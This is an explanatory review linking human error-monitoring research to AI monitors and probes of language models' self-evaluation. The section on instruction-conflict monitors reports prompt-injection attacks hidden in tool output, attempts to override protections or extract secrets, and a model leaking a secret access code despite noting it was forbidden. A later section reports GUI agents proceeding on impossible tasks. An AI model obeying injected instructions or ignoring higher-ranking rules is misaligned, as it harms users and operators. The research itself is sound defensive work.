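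Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* and asked people after each response whether it was correct, wrong or impossible to judge. Of the 33 volunteers, 21 were good at using the rule about flankers. They reported 82% of these errors when there was no middle letter and 84% when there was one. Again there was a Pe without a detectable ERN.

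The evidence for a missing ERN is incomplete. No response was correct on trials without a middle letter, so Dumsky and colleagues compared the errors with correct responses from other trials. They found no difference when the middle letter had appeared for 133 ms on those other trials, but a small one when it had appeared for 250 ms. The 133 ms comparison is probably fairer because those trials looked more like the ones with no letter. Even so, a direct test of whether the missing letter affected the ERN and Pe differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.054).

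The behavioural result doesn't depend on that comparison. A person can detect an error by noticing that a response breaks a rule, even if they don't know the correct response. For example, someone checking the travel budget could reject a negative hotel bill without working out the true price.

### Evidence from brain damage

Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, compared three groups of seven men: one with damage to the front (rostral) part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring prefrontal cortex, one with brain damage outside the frontal lobes, and one healthy. The men pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, ignoring the arrows above and below it, and then said aloud whether they had been right or wrong.

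The table gives the average voltage around the time of the key press, in microvolts, on trials where the other arrows pointed the opposite way:

| Group | After errors | After correct responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulate damage | −3.7 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Other brain damage | −6.1 | 4.4 | −10.6 |
| Healthy | −4.4 | 5.2 | −9.6 |

In the men with cingulate damage, the early brain signal differed much less between errors and correct responses, which made it a poor guide to whether a response was wrong. The difference was smaller mainly because correct responses produced a similar signal, not because the signal after errors had faded.

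The men with cingulate damage could still report their errors. On a measure of how well they told errors from correct responses, where 100 is perfect, they scored 97.7, the same as the other patients, while the healthy men scored 99.0. They also corrected errors and slowed down after them about as much as the others did. But they didn't become more accurate after an error. Their error rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than after a correct response, while the rate in the two comparison groups was about 3.6 points lower.

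Maier and colleagues conclude that the early signal is necessary for improving after an error but not for noticing it. The evidence that people can notice errors without the signal is fairly good, although scores so close to perfect could hide a small impairment. The claim that improvement depends on the signal is less certain. It rests on only six patients, because the researchers excluded one who had corrected every error. The damage might also have impaired the signal and the improvement separately.

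Other patients cast doubt on whether the anterior cingulate is essential. Maier and colleagues cite four people with damage to both its front and upper parts who could still notice their errors. Three had damage mostly on the left, so the right side may have taken over. Two other patients with damage to the upper part on one side had a normal ERN. But *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error* (Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues, 2009) cites patients with cingulate damage who kept repeating their errors.

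According to Maier and colleagues, damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes or to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, can weaken both the ERN and people's awareness of their errors. *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage* also reports that patients with thalamic damage noticed fewer of their errors in an antisaccade task.

It is uncertain where in the brain the Pe originates. Most studies place its source in the rostral anterior cingulate, according to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017), but the men in Maier and colleagues' study had damage there and still produced a Pe.

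### When typists trust the screen

Skilled typists can report errors they didn't make. In a study that Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump published in *Science* in 2010, 22 good typists copied 600 words, one at a time, while their typing appeared on a screen. The researchers secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted errors into correctly typed words (Discover, *If You Correct Typists' Mistakes While They Type, Do They Notice?*). They wanted to break the usual connection between what typists see and what their fingers feel (Medical Xpress, 2010).

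In their reports, the typists tended to take responsibility for errors the researchers had inserted on the screen and to miss their own errors if the researchers had corrected them. According to Memory Key, however, their typing slowed only after real errors, whether or not the errors remained visible. Logan and Crump proposed that typists have two monitoring processes. An inner loop follows the keystrokes and slows the fingers, while an outer loop checks the words on the screen and supports conscious reports.

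People can therefore report an error by inspecting the result, with little access to the signal that changed their behaviour. The screen normally shows what the fingers typed, so Logan and Crump had to make the two differ to find out which one the reports depended on.

The typists slowed down after errors they didn't notice, but the students in the antisaccade study did not. Their next correct eye movement took 349 ms to start after a noticed error and 321 ms after an unnoticed one, almost the same as their overall average of 323 ms. This may be because the researchers measured the typists' keystrokes almost immediately after an error, while the students' next eye movement came in a new trial more than a second later.

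### Does slowing down help?

People may slow down after an error out of caution, or only in reaction to an unexpected event. If the cause is caution, they should do better on the next trial.

The men with cingulate damage slowed down but didn't improve. Michelet and colleagues found the reverse in two macaque monkeys. The monkeys had to touch the color that went with a fruit, such as yellow for a banana, even when the picture of the fruit was a different color. They made errors on 24.2% of trials that followed an error and 28.7% of trials that followed a success, but their response times did not differ significantly. After an error, many neurons in the anterior cingulate responded more strongly to the warning signal at the start of the next trial. Stronger responses went with fewer errors, which suggests that the monkeys were more alert. However, the monkeys saw a black screen whenever they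 were wrong, so the experiment shows how they used information about an error, not how they detected it.

In the number task, people slowed by 11.5 ms after noticed errors and not measurably after unnoticed ones. The difference between the two was not reliable, so this doesn't establish that slowing depends on awareness. Accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points higher after an error, but most errors occurred on the rare trials with special or repeated numbers, and an easier trial usually followed. The increase was not significant once the researchers allowed for this and other influences. Misleading information, such as a large number in small print, slowed people more after noticed errors than after correct responses. It should have slowed them less if they had been focusing better.

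*Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing* links slowing after errors to the Pe, not the ERN. This would fit a reaction to surprise, since *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* links noticing an error to the brain's response to any rare and important event. But single-neuron recordings and some scalp studies have linked the ERN to slowing, so the question remains open. Slowing alone is poor evidence that a person has learned from an error.

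### Missed errors and false alarms

Like alcohol, lack of sleep and time pressure can shrink the ERN, according to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues. One explanation is that in these conditions the brain has a less accurate idea of the correct response, so an error produces a smaller mismatch.

A weaker ERN doesn't always change behaviour. *Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing* cites drugs and illnesses that altered the ERN but left post-error slowing intact. Schizophrenia is one example, and it can also leave the Pe intact. A 1997 study cited by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found the opposite effect with hypnosis, which almost abolished the Pe in highly susceptible people but left their ERN unchanged.

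Failing to notice errors may have consequences outside the laboratory. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* reports that poor error awareness is associated with inattention, lack of insight and repetitive behaviour in several conditions, including attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism and substance use disorder. These associations can't establish whether poor awareness causes the symptoms.

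Monitoring can also fail by producing false alarms. Obsessive-compulsive disorder may be an example, since people with it may keep checking things they have already done correctly. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (2025) associates the disorder with abnormal error detection. Michelet and colleagues speculate that the problem may lie in the response to an error signal. If an action doesn't resolve the signal, the person may keep repeating the action.

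A different kind of false alarm can arise in tasks with several steps. *Right but Still Lousy* (Löschner and Steinhauser, 2025) used a task whose overall result depended on every stage but became clear only at the last one. When people had made an error earlier, their final response could be correct and still lead to a bad result, and such responses produced a Pe. A classifier trained to detect this Pe could also detect the one that followed ordinary errors, which suggests the two have much in common.

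In the travel budget, a similar signal might appear at step 20, when a correct addition shows that the trip costs too much. The signal would be justified, but repeating the addition wouldn't help if the mistake was the choice of hotel at step 3.

### What counts as human performance?

These results make it hard to say whether an AI monitor is as good as a person. The students in the antisaccade study produced an ERN after errors they never reported, so a probe that detects errors in an agent's activations might match the ERN without matching human awareness of errors. An agent's statement that it made a mistake is not necessarily evidence of such awareness either, since the typists took the blame for errors they hadn't made. A fair comparison has to specify whether the monitor should detect an error, report it, correct it or prevent the next one, and measure that ability directly.

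A comparison between people and machines also has to use the same task for both. People noticed anywhere from 40% to more than 80% of their errors in the experiments described here, so a monitor that catches 60% could look better or worse than a person depending on which experiment it is compared with. The comparison would also need to include false alarms. The students who missed most of their eye-movement errors rarely reported an error that hadn't happened, and a monitor could easily catch more errors than they did by raising more false alarms.

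## Do AI models detect conflict as people do?

People handle a conflicting trial better when it follows another conflicting trial. In the Stroop task, they are better at naming the ink color of the word "red" printed in green if the previous word and its ink color also didn't match. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation. According to conflict-monitoring theory, competing responses produce a signal that makes the brain concentrate harder on the relevant information.

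An AI model detects conflict as people do only if incompatible answers compete inside it, something measures that competition, and the measurement changes what the model does next. If a model does worse on trials that contain conflicting information, that is evidence that answers compete, but not that anything measures the competition.

### Conflict adaptation in vision-language models

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the effect in 13 models that take both images and text as input. Each image contained two color words, and the model had to name their ink colors in order. Each word could match its ink or conflict with it. The two words never shared a color, in meaning or in ink, so a model couldn't do better on the second word just because a color was repeated.

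Hu measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct second color. When the second word conflicted with its ink color, 12 of the 13 models assigned a higher probability to the correct color if the first word had conflicted too. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which got every answer right, so the task was probably too easy for it to show the effect.

Hu then examined one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, by splitting its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear together with particular kinds of input. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when the first word had conflicted with its ink. Hu set this group to zero and counted the errors on conflicting second words:

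| First word | Errors before removal | Errors after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicted with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features hardly changed errors on matching second words, so the features help the model name the ink when the word names a different color. They are unlikely to be the whole source of the adaptation, because the first word still mattered after Hu removed them. The model still made almost three times as many errors after a matching word as after a conflicting one. Before the removal it had made seven times as many, so the features may contribute.

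It is unclear what the features represent. They were active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a color, which it had never done before. That looks more like losing track of the instructions than failing to detect conflict.

Hu also warns that conflict may simply clarify the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If the word is RED in blue ink, the answer "blue" shows that only the ink counts. The model writes this answer before it names the second color, so it has a clearer example to follow and could benefit without any conflict signal. The instructions explained the task carefully, but Hu can't rule out this explanation. A first word such as TABLE in blue ink could help separate the two explanations, because it would clarify the task without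 naming a conflicting color.

The timing also differs from the human design. People see one word, respond, and then see the next. The models received both words at once, so the "previous trial" was another part of the same picture.

### Interference in images and text

There is much more evidence that irrelevant information interferes with a model's answers. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 47 models 4,410 tasks based on the Stroop and flanker tests. Some used realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket labeled "skateboard". Average accuracy was 85.2% when the relevant and irrelevant information agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. In harder versions, which added a second conflict, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 29.7%.

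Models that work only with text have similar trouble. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six of them a flanker task with strings such as BBCBB. The models were nearly perfect when the flanking letters called for the same response as the middle one. When the letters conflicted, they were right about 40 to 60% of the time, no better than guessing, while people score 93 to 96%. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble identifying the middle letter. A model that can't find the middle of XXCXX will still answer correctly, because X and C call for the same response.

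*CogBattery* (2026) compared models directly with people on a Stroop task. Conflict lowered the models' accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5% and people's from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the gap between models and people was only about 9 percentage points, so small models account for much of this weakness.

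Wang and colleagues also found that performance depended on model size. On the ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, their larger models did about as well with conflict as without it. On the harder versions, small models scored around chance, while larger ones scored above chance without conflict and below chance with it. A score below chance means that the irrelevant information was systematically determining the answer.

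Wang and colleagues compare this pattern with people who have to respond at a set moment. People can only guess in the first 200 ms, then they tend to follow the distractor, and after about 400 ms they start to choose the right answer more often. The researchers conclude that a model's size plays the role of a person's processing time, and that control over conflicting information can emerge without a dedicated module.

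The second conclusion is reasonable for performance, since nobody built a conflict monitor into these models. The comparison with processing time is weaker. A person's answer improves as the same brain keeps working on the same stimulus, whereas Wang and colleagues compared different models. A larger model might do better because it identifies colors and arrows more reliably, without detecting any conflict.

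*CogBattery* notes that text versions of these tests leave out the demands of timing and movement. Timing matters because people's flanker errors are often hasty, and the conflict theory depends on processing that continues after the response. In the paper's go/no-go task, none of the nine larger models responded when it should have held back, while people wrongly responded on 21.4% of such trials. This hardly shows that the models have better self-control, because they didn't have to overcome a habit of pressing a key quickly.

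If models adjusted their behaviour as people do, they should also improve after being told that they were wrong. De Langis and colleagues tested this with a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without notice and the player must infer the new one from feedback. People usually need about two trials to find the new rule, and they get 70 to 80% of their answers right. The models got 27 to 44% right, did no better the longer a rule had been in force, and became less accurate over the 102 trials. These were models from 2024 that answered without written reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Still, the results suggest that a model can show interference, and perhaps even Hu's form of adaptation, without a general ability to adjust after errors.

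### The Modular Agentic Planner

Another approach is to add a monitor to an agent deliberately, as Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) did in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*. They had noticed that language models often attempt impossible moves, such as walking between two unconnected rooms, although the same models can identify these moves as impossible when asked about them separately. Their Modular Agentic Planner therefore uses separate prompts to give a language model several roles, including an Actor that proposes moves and a Monitor that checks them.

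The Monitor's designers compare it to the anterior cingulate cortex, the brain region that conflict-monitoring theory is about. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the 2025 *Nature Communications* version of their paper, lists conflict monitoring among the brain processes that inspired the design.

One of the main tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The researchers rewrote it as a puzzle about moving numbers between three lists. A number can leave a list only from the right-hand end, and it can join another list only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose list A contains 0 and 1, list B contains 2, and list C is empty. The planner might then proceed as follows:

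1. The Actor proposes moving 1 from A to B.
2. The Monitor checks each rule. The 1 is at the right-hand end of its list, but it is smaller than the 2 in list B, so the move is invalid.
3. The Monitor sends this explanation back to the Actor.
4. The Actor proposes moving 2 from B to C. The Monitor checks the rules again and accepts the move.

In the actual system, the Actor proposes two moves at a time, and the exchange continues until the Monitor has accepted two different moves or made ten checks. Other modules then predict where each accepted move would lead and choose the more promising one. If the Monitor hasn't accepted any move after ten checks, the planner uses the Actor's last proposal.

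With GPT-4 in every role, the planner solved 74% of the three-disk problems and made no invalid moves. Without the Monitor, it solved 27% of the problems, and 31% of its moves were invalid. Part of that drop was automatic, because a solution counted only if all its moves were valid. Removing the search through future moves lowered the share solved almost as much, to 32%, although all the moves were still valid.

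GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. How the Monitor works and what it missed are still relevant. In one run that the researchers analysed, the planner failed on 6 of 24 problems even though the Monitor made no mistakes. The planner failed because it made moves that led nowhere or went in circles, which the rules allow.

Despite the comparison with the brain, the Monitor checks whether moves break the rules rather than measuring response conflict. It should reject an illegal move even when the Actor strongly favours that move and there is little competition between responses. When two legal moves look equally good, it should accept both, although the competition is strong. This is more like what volunteers did in the flanker experiments with no middle letter, where they noticed that a response broke a known rule.

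Other designs borrow even less of the theory. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes a "conflict-aware" controller that helps a simulated character choose what to say, for example in a family dispute over an unpaid electricity bill. The controller adds emotionally important memories to the model's prompt. Amanlou and colleagues state that it resembles the anterior cingulate only in function.

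### Monitors for conflicting instructions

Agents receive instructions from several sources that can contradict each other. For example, the company that runs an agent might tell it to answer only in English, and a user might ask for French. Models are supposed to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the company's instructions (the system prompt) outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a document or a tool's output.

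In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested the English-only example on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked the model whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right.

Kariyappa and Suh at NVIDIA used this ability to build two monitors that needed no extra training. Each is the same model with a different prompt. The input monitor reads the conversation while the main model begins its answer. If it finds a conflict, the system discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the complete draft against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

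One experiment tested how well the monitors recognised conflicts in long conversations. The user's last message contradicted the system prompt in some conversations but not in others. "Format" conflicts concerned requirements such as word counts and capital letters, while "safety" conflicts involved attempts to override protections or extract secrets.

| Model and type of conflict | Input monitor: conflicts detected | Input monitor: unnecessary warnings | Output monitor: conflicts detected | Output monitor: unnecessary warnings |
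|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, format | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, format | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, format | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The figures for unnecessary warnings exclude alarms that a judge considered defensible, so the full false-alarm rates may be higher. The output monitor's detection rates measure how often it detected a conflict between the user's message and an instruction, not how often it caught a bad draft.

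Even so, most of these rates are impressive. The rates for GPT-5.3's input monitor on format conflicts correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 4.5, compared with 1.67 when Gemma 3 27B judged its own trivia answers. The tasks are very different, and detecting a format conflict is probably easier because the model can read both instructions, whereas checking a trivia answer requires knowledge it may not have.

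If only one message in 100 contained a format conflict, the input monitors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 would each raise about one correct alarm per 100 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's would also raise about 12 false alarms, and GPT-5.3's about two.

The alarms often improved the answers. Across the three models, the output monitor reduced violations of format instructions by 81 to 99%. In a separate test that hid malicious instructions in tools' output, both monitors reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma-4-31B from 3.69% to zero. The protection was weaker against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times. In that case, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%.

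The two monitors failed in different ways against this attacker. The input monitor had raised an alarm in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the main model broke the rule despite the warning. The output monitor more often accepted the bad draft. Even without a separate monitor, a model can recognize a rule and still break it. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly noted that a secret access code must not appear in the answer, but the answer included it.

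Checking also takes time. On requests with no conflict, the median response time was 46.8 seconds without a monitor, 54.8 seconds with the input monitor, and 69.4 seconds with the output monitor.

The input monitor detects conflict between two pieces of text, whereas the human theory concerns conflict between two active responses. In the Stroop task, the equivalent would be pointing out that the word RED is printed in blue, which a person can do without being tempted to say "red". A model that has lost track of the system prompt may follow the user without any competing response, so a measure of response conflict would stay low just when a warning is most needed. The monitor still shares a purpose with human conflict monitoring, because its warning indicates which instruction the model should favour.

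### Stopping when a task is impossible

Agents that operate a phone or computer by clicking and typing face a related problem when a user asks for something impossible. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) collected 2,296 such requests. About half contradicted themselves, for example by telling the agent to tap "Delete" to save a file. The rest didn't fit what was on the screen, for example by telling the agent to click a red button when every button was blue. The right response was to stop and report the problem.

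Most agents went ahead even when a task was impossible. On average, they completed more than 70% of the possible tasks but stopped correctly on fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. Some never checked whether the instruction made sense, while others mentioned the problem in their reasoning and clicked anyway.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ConflictGuard, begins with a prompt that tells the agent to check the instruction against common sense and the screen. It also reads the agent's activations just before the agent writes its action. To find out what to look for, the researchers recorded these activations for 600 pairs of possible and impossible instructions. For each of the two kinds of conflict, they calculated d, the main direction in which the activations differed within the pairs. While the agent runs, ConflictGuard raises an alarm if

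cos(h, d) > θ

where h is the current list of activations and θ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 if h and d point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the five models tested, the threshold was 0.10. An alarm for either kind of conflict changes the activations in some of the model's layers to

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction that makes stopping more likely than clicking, and α sets how far the activations move along v. If there is no alarm, the activations don't change.

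Averaged over the five models, ConflictGuard raised the success rate on impossible tasks from 6.91% to 58.63%. Success on possible tasks fell from 75.77% to 73.15%. This small drop is the closest thing to a false-alarm rate, but it misses any false alarm that didn't change the outcome, either because the push was too weak to stop the agent or because the agent would have failed anyway.

The alarm carries useful information. Applying the push all the time reduced success on possible tasks from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for another agent, UI-TARS. The prompt alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success on impossible tasks from 11% to 41%, while the full system reached 70%.

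What the alarm responds to is less certain. The impossible instructions may have a recognisable style because AI models wrote them, although people checked them afterwards. A simple classifier using only the wording raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success on self-contradictory requests from 9.6% to 38.7%. Style is unlikely to explain everything, however. On impossible requests from a different benchmark, ConflictGuard raised the same model's success from 19.2% to 73.2% without recalibration, although the prompt may account for some of that gain.

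The results were weaker on longer tasks, where the problem appeared only after several steps. In one example, a user wanted a canvas of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but the drawing app offered only 1,920 by 1,920. The unmodified agent noticed the difference and chose the larger canvas anyway. On 50 such tasks, the unmodified agent correctly stopped 2% of the time, compared with 12% with the prompt alone and 36% with ConflictGuard.

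ConflictGuard comes closer to human conflict monitoring than the planner's Monitor or the instruction monitors do, because a signal inside the agent directly changes its next action. But the signal reflects how much the current state resembles the states that impossible instructions produce, not how strongly clicking and stopping compete, so it could be high even when the agent strongly favors clicking. Also, a person who meets conflict in the Stroop task pays more attention to the ink and still answers, while ConflictGuard can only push the agent to stop.

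## Do language models register their own errors?

Researchers add ConflictGuard to a model, but a language model may also register its own errors without such an addition, much as people notice a slip. Models seem to evaluate their answers before anyone asks them to, but the evaluation predicts whether a model will endorse an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

Researchers have looked for this kind of self-knowledge since at least 2022, according to a literature review by Kumaran and colleagues. That year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate the probability that a proposed answer was true and the probability that they knew the answer to a question. Collin Burns and colleagues searched activations for knowledge of what is true without labeled examples. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell true statements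 from false ones. The classifiers were 60 to 80% accurate, even across topics, and did better than output probabilities, which also depend on sentence length and word frequency. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model's activations encoded the right answer but the model consistently wrote a wrong one.

Activations contain information about truth, but a language model may not use it to judge its own answers. In April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested directly whether models do. They based their predictions on the second-order model of human confidence, in which the signal that evaluates a choice is partly independent of the signal that produced it.

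### Why the position after the answer matters

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding, which means that the model always wrote the most probable token. Suppose a model answering "What is the capital of Australia?" gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4. It writes "Sydney". The low probability is a reason for doubt but, as with the 898 in the travel budget, consulting the same numbers again can't put Canberra ahead of Sydney. (This is exact only for one-token answers. In longer ones, the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer overall.)

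In these networks, the activations at each position can draw on all the earlier text but none of the later text. When the model chose "Sydney", it had only the question to work from. At the next token, such as a line break, it has both the question and the answer, so it can assess how well they fit. The word "Sydney" might also lead the model to recall facts about the city that the question alone did not. A later instruction to check the answer can't have prompted any evaluation at the line break.

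### The trivia experiment

The main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions in three stages:

1. The model gave a short answer, usually one to three tokens, without any reasoning. It then rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. A new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It could reply only "Y" or "N".
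3. The model saw its own verdict and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at first. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. After the third stage, its accuracy was 79.2%, a net gain of about 270 correct answers.

The verdict strongly affected whether the model changed its answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Because it had endorsed so many, endorsed answers still made up more than a third of the 856 wrong answers it changed. Whatever the verdict, only about a third of these changes led to the right answer, and most replaced one wrong answer with another.

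The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of error detection than the verdicts are. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the gain that the model must have used an evaluation of its first answer, because greedy decoding has no randomness and so rules out a lucky second draw. But the gain could also come from reasoning, which can improve accuracy without any error signal. Their instructions banned reasoning in the first answer, while the second answers often contained some.

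### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the line break after the answer. They compared these probes with the probability of the answer's tokens and the confidence that the model had stated. The table gives the AUROC for each prediction:

| What is being predicted | Token probability | Stated confidence | Other measures combined | Probe |
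|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer will change | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the change will fix it | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The combined measures include token probability and stated confidence. For the verdict on all answers, they also include whether the answer was correct. For the last two rows, they include how strongly the model favored "Y" over "N".

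Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicts which ones the model will reject. Stated confidence predicts this better, and the probe does so almost perfectly. The model's activations therefore contained most of the information about whether it would reject an answer before it had read the request to judge it, and its stated confidence reflected only part of that information. The wording and length of the questions and answers can't explain the result, since a classifier that used only those features scored 0.564.

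The AUROC of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, however, and not how well it detects errors. Even a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would miss 68% of the wrong answers, because the model's verdict accepts them. As a test of correctness, the yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of only 0.65, the average of the 32% of wrong answers it rejects and the 98% of correct answers it accepts. On the same task, token probability scored 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74. The verdict does badly partly because the model answers "Y" so often, and a graded version would probably do better. Even so, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct.

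The difference is even clearer in a second task, where Gemma had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the 3,395 "neutral" items analysed, Gemma endorsed 55% of its correct answers and 34% of its wrong ones, a sensitivity (d') of just 0.53. The probe still predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied this difference in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it could either commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would see, or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

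That difference could arise even if confidence reflected only the likely truth. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they tracked the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested what remained. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate signal for readiness to commit. Noise that affected both the rating and the decision would produce the same result, so the safer conclusion is only that the two share something unrelated to the truth.

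The activations are consistent with this. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, a probe at the line break after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe there predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appears after the model has answered.

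Confidence also affects what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that altering models' activations changed how often they withheld answers, and that shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. Stated confidence predicted whether models withheld answers, even though it was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

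People's confidence ratings are more informative than those of most models. In *CogBattery*, people's ratings distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with an average of 0.573 for the models. In the 41 models where token probabilities and stated confidence could be compared directly, token probabilities reached 0.763, slightly above the human figure, while stated confidence reached 0.569. These models had useful information about their errors that was largely missing from their ratings.

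This ranking doesn't always hold. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that either signal can look better depending on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical. Kumaran also found that when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of seven comparisons. Such models have usually settled on an answer by the time they write it, so the probability of the last token reveals little about doubts earlier in the reasoning.

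### Can a model tell which errors it can fix?

Kumaran and colleagues analyzed the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. None of the outward measures predicted which changes would succeed. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.614, which is better than chance but too weak for an agent to rely on when deciding which answers to revise.

The AUROC was higher in other tests. It was 0.679 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and 0.862 on the sentence task. When Gemma checked wrong answers that another model had written, it was between 0.81 and 0.86. This last test may be easier because the probe could do well by separating the questions that Gemma could answer from the few that it couldn't. Gemma had already answered most of those questions correctly itself, and 83 to 89% of its changes succeeded.

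Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by asking Gemma each question 20 times, with some randomness, to measure how reliably it answered correctly. The probe still improved predictions of the second answer after they allowed for this reliability. However, that analysis does not seem to be limited to the 856 changed errors, where the claim matters most.

The probes also don't reveal a universal signal of error. A probe trained on verdicts in the sentence task predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the sentence task. Probes for fixable errors performed close to chance when transferred between the tasks in either direction. What makes an error fixable seems to depend on the knowledge each task requires.

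### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can read information that the model itself ignores. To find out what the model used, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in its activations while it checked 1,000 trivia answers. First they replaced the tokens of each answer with averages from other questions, so that the model couldn't tell which answer it was checking. Its sensitivity (d') fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then put back the original activations at a single position and layer, a method called activation patching. Gemma has 62 layers, and the table shows where each position had its largest effect:

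| Position restored | Layer | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
| Next token after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity. Restoring the token right after it had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too. The order of the layers suggests that the evaluation starts at the answer, accumulates at the line break and then reaches the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict.

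In the opposite intervention, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activations with an average, which hardly changed sensitivity. Doing the same to the answer's last token eliminated sensitivity at layer 22, where d' fell to −0.21. At layer 27, d' was 0.82 after averaging only the answer's last token and 0.31 after averaging both positions. So the line break can carry the evaluation, but the model doesn't depend on it, because the end of the answer holds much of the same information. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with 70% recovery at the line break.

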